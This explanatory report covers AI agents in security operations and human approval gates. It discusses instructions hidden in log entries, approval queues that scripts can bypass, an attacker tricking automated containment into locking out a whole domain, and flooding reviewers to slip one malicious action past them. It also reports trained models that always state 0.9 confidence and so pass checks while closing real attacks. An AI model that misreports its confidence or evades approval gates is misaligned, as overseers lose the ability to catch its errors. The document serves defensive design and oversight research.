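Koutidis and colleagues built two defenses for their system. The first screens the language model's inputs and outputs, since an attacker can hide instructions in a log entry. The second is a closed list of actions, with checks on arguments and commands.

The test of the screening used harmful prompts from three published collections, disguised as log entries and in some cases altered further, for example by encoding the text. On its own, the model flagged 50 of the 200 hostile entries (25.0%). With NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for filtering a model's inputs and outputs, the system caught 189 (94.5%) and wrongly blocked one of 1,000 harmless entries. The median time per request rose from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds, because a request that passes needs three calls to a model instead of one. Using a smaller model to decide which entries needed full screening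 cut the time to 0.18 seconds, but the system then caught only 58% of the hostile entries.

Even the best of these results leaves about one hostile entry in 20 undetected, so the second defense matters. The researchers tried it in a live test with three kinds of simulated attack and 54 alerts. The model proposed 41 actions:

| Simulated attack | Proposed actions | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated password guessing | 36 blocks of the attacker's address | Right action and target |
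| A program giving the attacker remote control | 1 order to kill a process | Right action, wrong target |
| Misuse of a valid account | 4 blocks of the attacker's address | The expected action was to disable the account |

All 41 actions waited for manual approval and none ran. According to the paper, the argument check would have rejected the order to kill a process because the target had the wrong format, but the test never reached that check. The four orders to block addresses are more troubling. Blocking an address is on the closed list and the addresses were valid, so nothing in the checks described in the paper would have stopped them. The attacker could still have used the stolen account from another address, and only an approver who understood the attack would have noticed that the response was inadequate.

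*SENTINEL-RL* reports that its system completes a cycle from detection to human approval in a median of 6.3 seconds. Its breakdown of that time has no human stage:

| Stage | Median seconds |
|---|---|
| Detecting the suspicious activity | 2.31 |
| Retrieving the relevant part of the network map | 0.08 |
| Converting the map into numbers | 0.05 |
| Choosing an action | 0.04 |
| Checking the evidence | 0.07 |
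| Writing an explanation for the analyst | 3.78 |
| Total | 6.33 |

Timing stops when the recommendation appears on the analyst's screen, so the figure measures how fast the system can produce an approval request. Total containment time also includes the time an analyst needs to notice the request, read it and decide, plus the time to make the change.

The paper is also inconsistent about which changes need approval. Its architecture description says that no infrastructure change happens without a human click, and a table of safeguards requires sign-off for any configuration change. But its three-tier gate lets reversible containment run without human approval. A team copying the design would have to decide which version to follow.

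*SENTINEL-RL* describes two further safeguards. A sandbox tries each containment action on a simulated copy of the network to see whether it would, for example, cut off the only server that translates web addresses. Each action also has a rollback script that an analyst can run with one click. The evaluation covers data loading, alert speed, detection accuracy and response time, but doesn't test either safeguard. The reported precision of 0.91 and recall of 0.87 measure how well the system recognizes attacks. They don't measure whether it would contain an attack in the right way, because the trained part of the system chooses which evidence to look at and when to give a verdict.

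### Control and the appearance of control

An approval screen can record a decision without affecting what happens next. Jarmak designed an approval queue in her own systems to reserve certain decisions for people, but when she audited it, she found that it did not. When components were missing, scripts could skip the step where they should have waited for a person. The software also built commands without validating them, so there was no firm guarantee that the command it ran was the one the person had reviewed. This is one developer's account of her own tools, so it can't show how common such failures are. But the same faults could occur in a SOC if an old script still had access to the firewall.

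Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person can oversee a system effectively only under four conditions:

- **Causal power:** The person can change what happens. In the company's case, rejecting the deletion has to leave rule 48 in place. The paper gives a broken stop button as an example of a "pseudo-option", which only seems to offer control.
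- **Epistemic access:** The person knows enough about the situation, the risks and the available responses. An approver who sees only "delete rule 48" doesn't know what traffic the rule allows.
- **Self-control:** The person can choose freely, act on the choice and stay attentive. A queue that is too long to read or too dull to concentrate on undermines this.
- **Fitting intentions:** The person wants to reduce the risk in question. An approver who mainly wants to clear the queue doesn't meet this condition.

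The conditions come from a conceptual argument that draws on psychology, law, philosophy and computer science, and the paper doesn't test them experimentally. They are still useful for finding faults. Jarmak's queue lacked causal power because scripts could bypass it, and its reviewers lacked epistemic access if the command they saw could differ from the one that ran.

Jarmak also distinguishes mechanical gates, which block an action until some condition is true, from attentional gates, which require a person's decision. A mechanical gate may enforce the wrong condition, and someone may approve a request at an attentional gate without reading it. Deleting rule 48 requires both kinds of gate, since a person judges whether the rule should be deleted and the program won't delete it without that person's permit. An instruction in an agent's memory, like the one at PocketOS, is neither kind of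 gate.

### A test plan

The evaluations of the two security systems don't report what happens when an approver rejects an action. Jarmak proposes testing this by making a gate's parts fail one at a time and trying each decision an approver could make. The plan below adapts her proposal to firewall deletions and adds tests for the problems described above.

| Test | Required result |
|---|---|
| Approve a correct deletion | The program deletes that rule and no other |
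| Reject a deletion, then have the agent propose it again | The rule stays, and the second proposal needs its own decision |
| Change "delete" to "disable" | The gate repeats its checks, and only the approved edit runs |
| Ignore a request until it times out, then approve it | The request goes to the second approver, and the late approval has no effect |
| Switch off the policy software, the dry run and the log, one at a time | The gate refuses the deletion each time and alerts someone |
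| Renumber the rules after approval | The program deletes the approved rule under its new number or asks again |
| Use the same approval twice | The second attempt fails |
| Ask to delete a whole group of rules under an approval for one | The gate refuses |
| Send the command straight to the firewall from the agent's account, an old script and any token on the agent's machine | The firewall refuses every attempt |
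| Cut the connection just after sending the command | The program checks the firewall before it retries |

The first test is needed because a gate that blocked everything would pass most of the others. Testers should work on a separate copy of the firewall, since a failed test on the real one would cause the accident the gate is meant to prevent. They should use the agent's and approvers' ordinary accounts, because an administrator's account may have permissions that those accounts lack. After each test, they should check the firewall's configuration as well as the gate's log, because the log might record a rejection even though the rule is gone.

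Jarmak also recommends asking approvers what risk they think they are checking for and comparing their answers with what the system does. An approver at the company might believe that the dry run has confirmed that rule 48 is malicious, when it has only shown which connections would stop working. In that case, nobody is checking whether the rule should be deleted.

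## Setting the threshold for acting without approval

A gate that lets some actions run without approval needs a threshold to compare each score with. The fictional company chose 0.90 for laptop isolations before it had any evidence for that figure. It could instead have calculated a threshold from the costs of mistakes, delays and reviews.

### Weighing a mistake against a delay

The calculation needs four quantities, with all the costs in the same currency:

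- **p** is the probability that the action is warranted.
- **F** is the cost of a wrong action.
- **D** is the harm from delay if the action is warranted.
- **r** is the cost of a review.

If the gate lets the action run at once, the company loses F whenever the action is wrong, so the expected cost is (1 − p)F. If the gate holds the action, the company always pays r, and it also loses D when the action was warranted. Assume for now that the reviewer is perfect and stops every wrong action. The expected cost of review is then r + pD, and acting at once is cheaper when

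(1 − p)F < r + pD

which rearranges to

p > (F − r) / (F + D)

Here is the result for two kinds of action, using invented costs. A domain administrator is someone whose account controls the other accounts and machines on a Windows network.

| | Isolate an employee's laptop | Disable a domain administrator |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of review (r) | 20 | 20 |
| Cost of a wrong action (F) | 200 | 200,000 |
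| Harm from delay (D) | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Threshold | 180 / 2,200 = 0.08 | 199,980 / 220,000 = 0.91 |

The general principle is to choose whatever has the lowest expected cost. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) applied it to classification software. Two recent papers use simpler versions of the formula. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) leaves out delay, which gives a threshold of 1 − r/F. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) leaves out the cost of review. In its example, missing an attack costs ten times as much as a false alarm, so an alert deserves investigation once the chance of an attack reaches 1/11, or about 0.09.

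Leaving out delay doubles the threshold for laptops, from 0.45 with D at 200 to 180/200 = 0.90 with D at zero. The company's original figure of 0.90 is therefore right only if an infected laptop can wait in the queue without doing any harm.

D is also hard to estimate because it depends on how fast attacks spread and how long requests wait. The company can lower D by answering requests faster. If it cut D for laptops from 2,000 to 1,000, the threshold would rise to 0.15 and more isolations would go to a person.

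### Why the answer can look wrong

Just above the 0.08 threshold, isolating laptops without review costs less than reviewing them first, even though most of the isolations are mistakes. If the company isolates 100 laptops that each have a 10% chance of being infected, 90 employees will lose work unnecessarily, at a cost of 90 × 200 = 18,000. Reviewing all 100 costs 2,000 for the reviews and 20,000 for the delay to the ten warranted isolations, or 22,000 in total.

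The calculation treats each mistake separately, though, and 90 wrong isolations in one morning would do far more damage than 90 spread over a year. The company's hourly limit on isolations therefore has to apply before the threshold.

Doctors face a similar decision when a patient's diagnosis is uncertain. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviews attempts to find the probability of tuberculosis at which treatment becomes worthwhile. Calculations put it at around 2% to 3%, but most physicians said they would not treat below 20% to 50%. One possible reason is that doctors give more weight to harm they cause than to harm they allow. Security staff may likewise give more weight to locking out a colleague than to letting an attack continue.

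The intuitive answer may account for something the calculation left out. In a Rwandan study that the review covers, adding money and regret to the calculation raised the threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%. If the company's staff find 0.08 unacceptable, they should look for a harm missing from F, such as employees no longer reporting suspicious emails because they fear losing their laptops.

The formula also covers only two of the gate's three options, since a gate can refuse an action outright. Let H be the harm if a warranted action never happens. A perfect review is then worth its cost when r + pD is less than pH, or

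p > r / (H − D)

If leaving an infected laptop connected costs 12,000, this gives 20/10,000 = 0.002. The gate would refuse to isolate a laptop if the probability of infection is below 0.2%, hold the isolation for approval between 0.2% and 8%, and let it run above 8%. Doctors also have a middle range, in which they should order a test before deciding. For hospital patients with HIV and possible tuberculosis, de Rooij and colleagues report estimates of this range of 8.2% to 97% if the patient is stable and 0.08% to 23% if not, so both ends are lower when the case is urgent.

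### When the reviewer misses most mistakes

Real reviewers let some wrong actions through. Suppose the reviewer stops only a share s of them but never rejects a right one. Holding an action then costs r + pD + (1 − p)(1 − s)F, and the threshold becomes

p > (sF − r) / (sF + D)

The only change is that sF replaces F, because review saves only the part of F that the reviewer catches. Research on human approvers found a catch rate of 13.6% in one setting. With s at 0.136, sF for the domain administrator is 27,200, and the threshold falls from 0.91 to 27,180/47,200, or about 0.58.

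A company would be responding poorly if it followed this result mechanically and loosened the approval requirement for its most dangerous action because its staff are bad at checking it. The costs at p = 0.6, just above the new threshold, show why.

| Option | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.4 × 200,000 = 80,000 |
| Reviewer who stops 13.6% of wrong actions | 20 + 12,000 + 69,120 = 81,140 |
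| Reviewer who stops half, at ten times the cost per review | 200 + 12,000 + 40,000 = 52,200 |
| Perfect reviewer | 20 + 12,000 = 12,020 |

Skipping the weak review saves 1,140, while making it perfect would save 69,120. Using a reviewer who stops half the mistakes leads to much smaller losses than acting at once, and the losses would still be smaller if the more careful review doubled the harm from delay. The lower threshold is correct only in that a nearly useless review isn't worth waiting for. The company has much more to gain from improving the review than from lowering the threshold.

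In *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), a junior agent can pass a task to a more capable senior agent. At the last step, the junior escalates if the probability it assigns to being right is below the senior's reliability minus the ratio of the cost of escalating to the cost of an error. This threshold is lower when the senior is less reliable, so a less reliable senior gets fewer cases.

F may also rise as the gate gets looser, because one unreviewed mistake can become the basis for the next. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes this effect in a model that compares the expected harm of one unreviewed action with the cost of reviewing it. When the harm is about a third of the review cost, the lowest-cost arrangement leaves 78% of actions unreviewed. The share falls to 8% when the harm is 80% of the review cost, and to zero once the harm exceeds that cost. Because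 the model has no term for delay, following it would mean reviewing isolations that are too urgent to wait, but the risk of accumulating errors still applies to the administrator's account.

### Confidence, probability and precision

The formula is only as good as p, and products attach the word "confidence" to at least three different numbers.

A model's **stated confidence** is a number it writes along with its answer. This number may not match how often the model is right. The scores in Roy and Singh's prototype were stated confidences.

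The probability used in the formula must be **calibrated**, meaning that it matches observed frequencies. For example, about 90% of the proposals marked 0.90 should turn out to be right.

A detector's **precision** is the share of its positive verdicts that are correct. Because it describes a group of verdicts, it can't show how likely any one of them is to be correct.

A useful score has to be well calibrated, but it also has to discriminate, which means giving higher values to right proposals than to wrong ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a constant score equal to overall accuracy has no calibration error but can't separate right answers from wrong ones. If 80% of the agent's proposals are right and it scores every one at 0.80, any threshold will either let them all run or hold them all.

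Precision has a different weakness because it depends on how common attacks are. *When Benign Is Unverified* (2026) tested software that looks for malware in snapshots of computers' memory. When the software gave a definite verdict, it flagged 11 of 25 malicious snapshots and 5 of 16 harmless ones. Its precision was therefore 0.69 in a test collection where 61% of snapshots were malicious. If only 1% were malicious, the same detection and false-alarm rates would give a precision of 0.014, or about 70 false alarms for every correct one. The sample is small, but the arithmetic applies to any detector, so a vendor's precision figure may not hold at a company where attacks make up a smaller share of cases than in the vendor's tests.

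Precision is also an average over everything above the threshold. Suppose the agent isolates 1,000 machines and is right on all 900 with the highest scores and on 90 of the other 100. Its precision is 99%, but the threshold has to be set by the cases nearest to it, where the agent is right only 90% of the time. For the domain administrator's account, where the threshold is 0.91, actions with that 90% accuracy should wait for approval even though overall precision is 99%.

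Finally, p is the probability that the action is warranted, which can be much lower than the probability that the alert is real. In Koutidis and colleagues' live test, the misuse of a valid account was real, but the model proposed blocking an address when it should have disabled the account. *OpenSec* (2026), a test of incident-response agents, treats knowing when to contain as a separate skill from classifying alerts. In one comparison, GPT-5.2 took containment action at the fourth step, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 investigated for 70% of the episode before acting, a difference that an alert-classification score would not measure.

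### How well language models judge themselves

On ordinary questions, language models are somewhat overconfident. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. Their stated confidence averaged 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. The gap was widest on hard questions. When the models had to predict a person's age at death to within a year, their stated confidence averaged 34.2%, but the true chance of being right was 9.6%. On easy questions, the models tended to be underconfident.

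Models differ widely in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 private multiple-choice questions to 15 models and scored them by the average squared gap between stated probability and outcome, where lower is better. The two best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103. Guessing at random and stating 25% every time would score 0.1875, and five models did worse. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, so a company can't infer one quality from the other. It also can't assume that a newer or cheaper model from the same family will behave like the one it tested.

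An agent's task is harder than a multiple-choice question because success depends on many steps. The clearest evidence comes from coding agents. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), three models attempted 100 programming tasks, and the same models then estimated whether the finished work was correct.

| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success |
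|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

A team can correct this kind of bias by rescaling the scores against known outcomes. For GPT-5.2 Codex, rescaling cut the average gap between predicted and actual success to about one percentage point, but it could not improve the model's ability to tell good work from bad. Given a random success and a random failure, the model scored the success higher only 58% of the time, when chance would give 50%. An approval gate would have to rely on estimates made before the work began, and these were only a little better for that model, at 62%. For the other two models, they were 64% and 53%. After rescaling, a security agent with the same weakness would give nearly every proposal a similar score.

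Training can improve an agent's predictions of its own success. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model to predict whether it would complete household tasks in a text-based simulation, and its calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. In a related experiment on recorded tasks, its ability to tell successes from failures rose from near chance to between 68% and 85%, depending on the environment. However, a simple predictor that used only how far the agent had got and how much it had written did as well or better in two of the three environments. Teams should compare a resource-intensive confidence score with a simple baseline like this before relying on it.

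Part of the problem may be how models report their confidence. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models contain well-calibrated information about their own accuracy, but that this information is almost unrelated to the confidence they state. Customers of commercial models usually can't read it because they don't have access to the model's internals.

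Training can also make a confidence score useless. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated a large company's security alerts and let models close those they classified as harmless. A fixed policy accepted a closure only if the model's output gave a confidence of at least 0.9 and a separate risk score was below 0.9. Several small models that Canale had trained for the task always output 0.9, because all their training examples did, so every closure passed the confidence check. In one version, the model's verdict determined whether 25 detected attacks stayed in the analysts' queue, and it removed 15 of them. Canale suggests, but did not test, calculating confidence outside the model's text, for instance from the probability the model assigns to its verdict, and calibrating it on alerts kept out of training.

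Teams should also keep the threshold outside the model, because one line of ordinary code can compare a prediction's likely accuracy with the threshold and get it right every time. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told eight models how accurate a prediction was likely to be and let them decide whether to act on it or escalate, in tasks such as approving loans and moderating comments. Some models started acting at about 53% accuracy, while others still preferred to escalate at over 90%. Neither size nor model family predicted a model's threshold. Telling Qwen3.5-9B that an error was four times as bad as escalating raised its share of correct decisions only from 62.0% to 63.9%, although adding extended reasoning raised it to 78.8%.

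### What Microsoft Defender's 99% means

Microsoft Defender's automatic attack disruption, a widely available product, contains attacks without prior human approval. It combines signals from computers, accounts, email and cloud services into one incident, identifies the machines and accounts the attacker controls, and contains them, for example by cutting off a device or suspending an account. It uses a mix of machine learning methods, including small language models.

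Microsoft says that Defender maintains a confidence level of "99% or higher" for containment actions, and defines confidence as the precision of its detectors on real production data. It validates new detectors in audit mode before letting them act, and then releases them gradually. Its experts review the actions afterwards and look for anomalies. The fictional company could copy the audit mode by having its agent spend a few months recording the isolations it would have made, which would provide outcomes for calibration without putting anyone's work at risk.

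Even when the figure for all containment actions is 99%, the figure for a particular group can be much worse. The numbers below are invented, not Microsoft's results.

| | Actions | Wrong | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workstations | 9,900 | 50 | 99.5% |
| Servers | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| Total | 10,000 | 100 | 99% |

Half of the server actions are wrong, but there are too few of them to change the overall error rate much. These errors could still cause most of the damage, so the error rate needs to be measured separately for each action class.

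*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) found that GPT-5 sorted 97.1% of a set of 35 alerts correctly. The model recognized all 30 false alarms but only four of the five attacks, so its accuracy on the alerts that mattered most was 80%. Five attacks are too few for a firm estimate, and samples are often this small for the rarest and most serious cases.

Formal guarantees can have the same weakness. Li (2026), in *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions*, argues that a limit on average risk across all cases has structural shortcomings as a gate for automated decisions. Suppose a vendor guarantees that no more than 1% of alerts will lead to a wrong action. If the agent acts on only 1% of alerts, all of its actions could be wrong and the guarantee would still hold.

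Microsoft also limits some actions by type of target. Automatic device isolation, which it added in 2026, currently applies only to workstations enrolled in Defender. Microsoft describes the isolation as time-limited, and security staff can end it early. At one customer, QNET, the feature isolated a machine 128 seconds after the first alert, but a single success can't show how often it isolates the wrong machine.

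Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* explains how customers can set their own limits by exempting user accounts and IP addresses, or by choosing a level of automation for each group of devices, from full to none. Lowering the level for a device group also affects Defender's other automated investigations. Microsoft advises against exclusions because they give attackers more opportunities, but recommends them over turning attack disruption off.

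### Limits that no score can override

*Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026), a paper for the SANS Institute, a security training organization, showed that an attacker can turn automated containment against the company it protects by inducing the system to take high-confidence actions that shut users out. According to CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026), the system was the attack disruption feature in Microsoft Defender, and it disabled all 18 identities in a test domain, including the domain administrator, so nobody could get into the domain. Microsoft declined to comment on the paper and said that customers should keep the feature enabled, use targeted exclusions where they need them, and reverse actions when necessary.

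The test used one small domain, so it can't show how likely this is at a real company, but it does show that a higher threshold would be a weak defense, because the system had already reached the required confidence. A calibrated score reflects how often similar evidence was right in the past. If an attacker can produce that evidence, the past frequency no longer applies. The formula also covers only one action at a time. Disabling each of 18 accounts might look worthwhile on its own, but the last administrator's account matters far more once the others are disabled.

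The company may also see too few actions involving domain administrators to judge the agent's accuracy. To be 95% sure that at least 91% of these actions are right, it would need 32 in a row without a mistake, which would take 16 years if the agent proposes two a year.

Privileged targets therefore need hard limits that apply whatever the score. Enriquez calls for both privilege-aware safeguards and system-wide constraints. The fictional company could require approval for every domain administrator account, forbid the agent from disabling the last two working ones, and cap how many accounts of any kind it may disable in an hour. The cap and the ban matter most if reviewers are unreliable, since software can enforce both without relying on a person to spot a mistake. The company would also have to enter matching exclusions in Defender, because Defender's built-in actions don't pass through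 the company's own gate.

Such limits cost money. If the agent's 99% confidence about a domain administrator is justified, acting at once has an expected cost of 2,000 under the earlier assumptions, while a perfect review costs 19,820, nearly all of it from delay, so the company pays an extra 17,820 each time. If losing the whole domain would cost 5 million, the rule is worth having if it prevents that loss at least once in about 280 such cases. The company can't know how often it would, but an attacker who learns that the trick works has a reason to repeat it.

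Microsoft's objection to exclusions still needs an answer, because a domain administrator's account is also the one an intruder most wants. When an exempt account would otherwise have been disabled automatically, someone who can decide what to do should be called immediately. A narrower action may be safe to run in the meantime. Defender, for instance, can contain a user on the devices it protects without disabling the account, which Microsoft says preserves normal business communication where possible. The company should test that step on its own administrators' accounts first, because blocking one of them on every protected machine could cause much the same lockout.

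## How well people judge proposed actions

Requiring a person to approve every change to a domain administrator's account helps only if that person refuses the wrong ones. The approver has to understand the change, look for evidence against it and, if it is wrong, refuse it before it runs. For firewall rule 48, the approver has to know what traffic the rule allows and find out whether an engineer added it for a good reason. Both have to happen quickly, because data may be leaving the company while the approver checks.

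Two error rates show how well an approver judges proposed actions: the share of wrong actions they approve and the share of right actions they reject. Both matter, since someone who rejected every request would never approve a wrong action. Most measurements so far come from people supervising coding agents. None of the experiments described here tested SOC analysts approving containment actions.

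### One dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers approved or rejected commands that Claude Code proposed in a test environment. A research vendor had recruited them for a coding study. They knew that the vendor was evaluating them but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

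The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. A classifier, a model that decides whether each command may run, stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of them stopped, and the rest of the table follows by subtraction.

| | Classifier stopped it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

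The classifier missed 116 commands, and the testers stopped only six of those, so using these testers as a second check would have added very little.

Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Part of that drop may be because people who click quickly see more requests, and so make up more of the testers who got that far. Either way, fatigue explains only a small part of the misses, because testers who stayed as alert as they were at the start would still have missed about 83% of the commands.

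People may do better at work, because the testers had no systems of their own to protect and may have cared more about finishing the task than about what happened to a test environment. But the danger they faced was visible in the text of the command, whereas a wrong containment action can look exactly like a right one, as the four misjudged address blocks did in Koutidis and colleagues' test.

Anthropic was also evaluating its own product in the article that announced it as the default. The article gives no figure for how often the testers rejected harmless commands, so the experiment measures only one of people's two error rates. The company still advises customers to review the agent's high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, which would include many of a security agent's changes.

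The article also reports that users approve 97% of permission requests and treats this as a sign that they approve out of habit. The figure is weak evidence by itself, because a careful reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, which suggests that they read some requests more closely than others. But they may reject a plan just because they prefer a different approach.

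### Months of reviewing agents' code

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for a slower change in how people review. They studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code changes by AI agents in open-source projects. The 11,429 reviews spanned about seven months. They divided each person's reviews into ten groups, from earliest to latest.

| | Earliest tenth | Latest tenth |
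|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that asked for corrections | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

The trend did not hold for everyone. Between their earlier and later reviews, 52% of people became more approving, 28% became less approving and 20% did not change.

One explanation is habituation, in which people look less closely at something they have seen many times. Another is that the agents got better, in which case reviewers were right to approve more. All the main agents received updates during the study.

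Yu and colleagues favor habituation as the explanation for the rise in approval. The changes did not get smaller, and a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the date did. Reviewers who became more approving also tended to comment less. In the same projects, approval of code written by people fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general.

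Better agents could also explain these findings. Good code gives reviewers less to comment on, so comments would fall even if people still read every line. The contrast with human code would also appear if only the agents had improved. Each reviewer's experience grows over time, so the effects of experience and time are hard to separate. The researchers acknowledge that they did not measure code quality directly, so the study can't show whether the extra approvals were mistakes.

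In Anthropic's experiment, the planted command was dangerous whenever it appeared, so better agents can't explain why testers missed it more often later in a session. But a decline within a session doesn't show what happens over seven months.

Reviewing code also differs from approving actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* and found that 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems did this more often than those who didn't.

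People's accounts of their own habits are more favorable than the experiment's results. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests in *Let the Agent Do It?*. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% that they approve by default, and 33.6% that they had become less careful over time. About three quarters said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. If that is true, people may judge firewall deletions better than routine commands, but a survey can't measure how many bad requests they catch.

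### Rules that hand the decision back

A company might avoid tired approvers by having people set rules in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and 7, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond them.

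One group approved or rejected every action. A second group approved or rejected only the actions that a model did not let run automatically. A third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Person decides everything | Model decides what to ask | Person sets rules first |
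|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Approved when asked about an excessive action | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| All excessive actions that ran | 40.3% | 46.1% | 60.4% |

People in the third group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions later. Of the 148 excessive actions that ran, they had approved 133 individually, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

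The 66.8% figure exaggerates the difference between the groups. People who chose "never" for a kind of action got no requests about it, so the more permissive participants answered those requests. The last row avoids this by counting every excessive action, and the third group still did worst.

Yan added participants to the third group after the random assignment had ended, but the result was similar without them. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference from the first group was statistically significant. The participants had no real money or data at risk, and some may have welcomed actions that the study counted as excessive, such as a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which nearly everyone approved.

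The second group's results matter most for an approval gate. The model sent all seven excessive actions to a person, as a good gate should, and people approved almost half of them. An "always ask a person" rule in the fictional company's table has the same weakness, but the company's ban on disabling the last two domain administrators avoids it.

### When more requests make things worse

If people get worse as requests accumulate, sending them more can let more wrong actions through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explored this with a simulation based on 125 actions that a coding agent might propose. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action until the number of requests reaches a fixed capacity. Beyond that, the chance of catching one is

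chance = 1 − 0.02 × (requests so far − capacity)

and never falls below 0.2. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer has a 60% chance of catching a dangerous action at the 45th request and a 20% chance from the 65th onward.

Suppose the fictional company's agent proposes 125 actions in a shift, and ten are wrong. If the gate sends only the 25 riskiest to an analyst, and these include eight of the wrong ones, the analyst catches all eight and two get through. If the gate sends all 125, with the wrong ones spread evenly among them, the analyst catches about five and the rest get through. Each extra request may expose a mistake, but it also makes the analyst less likely to catch mistakes in later requests.

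Turan's own results have the same pattern.

| Requests before the reviewer tires | Best share to send | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Missed if every action goes to the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan assumes the fatigue curve and acknowledges that the result follows from it. The simulated reviewer starts out perfect, while Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands from the beginning. A company therefore can't use 64% as a target. The argument also depends on the gate identifying risky actions accurately. If it doesn't, sending reviewers fewer requests mostly lets more wrong actions run without review.

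The same paper tried to measure how much reviewers disagree about risk, but its reviewers were three personas played by a language model. Their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The "pragmatic" persona called 87 of the 125 actions safe, and the "cautious" one called 45 safe. Those differences come from the instructions given to the model, so they are weak evidence of how much real analysts would disagree.

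Attackers can also exploit reviewer fatigue. In another of Turan's simulations, an attacker hides one malicious action among many harmless ones. When the gate sent 88% of the harmless actions to the reviewer, an attack hidden among 50 harmless actions had a 40% chance of success. When the gate sent 26%, the attack failed until there were about 100 harmless actions. This risk is greater in a SOC than in most coding work because an intruder can set off false alerts on purpose.

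### What security staff report

Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organizations. Each practitioner rated five risks of using language models, and over-reliance was rated highest. They worried most that an analyst would accept a model's wrong answer and miss an attack. A few admitted that they don't always check the model's output.

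They said people stop checking because of time pressure and exhaustion. Analysts may also lack the expertise to find the mistake, get used to the tool or feel less responsible for a shared decision, and a model can give a coherent explanation for a wrong answer. One manager described how analysts skip one review because it is easier, then another, until the model is making more of the decisions without anyone noticing.

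These findings are perceptions, not measurements of performance. The researchers also recruited people for an interview about language models and put over-reliance on the list themselves, which may have made it more prominent. Still, the study shows that security staff recognize over-reliance in their own work.

Most of the practitioners wanted models to err toward false alarms and leave the final check to people. That makes sense if people check carefully, but it sends more requests to analysts whom the same practitioners describe as tired and short of time.

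The direction of the findings about coding should carry over to a SOC more reliably than their size. Approvers in both settings see long runs of mostly harmless requests and often have to judge an action from a short description. Analysts have more training in spotting attacks, and checking suspicious activity is their job rather than an interruption to it. But they often have less time, and an attacker may have written some of the evidence they read.

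The consequences of refusal also differ, since a developer who rejects a command usually loses a few minutes, while an analyst who rejects a justified isolation leaves ransomware connected to the network. This could make analysts approve more readily than developers. The fictional company therefore has to measure its own analysts' catch rate instead of using 13.6% in its threshold formula.

### Evidence that is cheap to check

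Changing what the approver sees has the best experimental support among the remedies. Jarmak points out that a reviewer can look ineffective because the interface hid the evidence. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that asks to build a program. Nothing in the request reveals that a malicious component will read the user's login key during the build.

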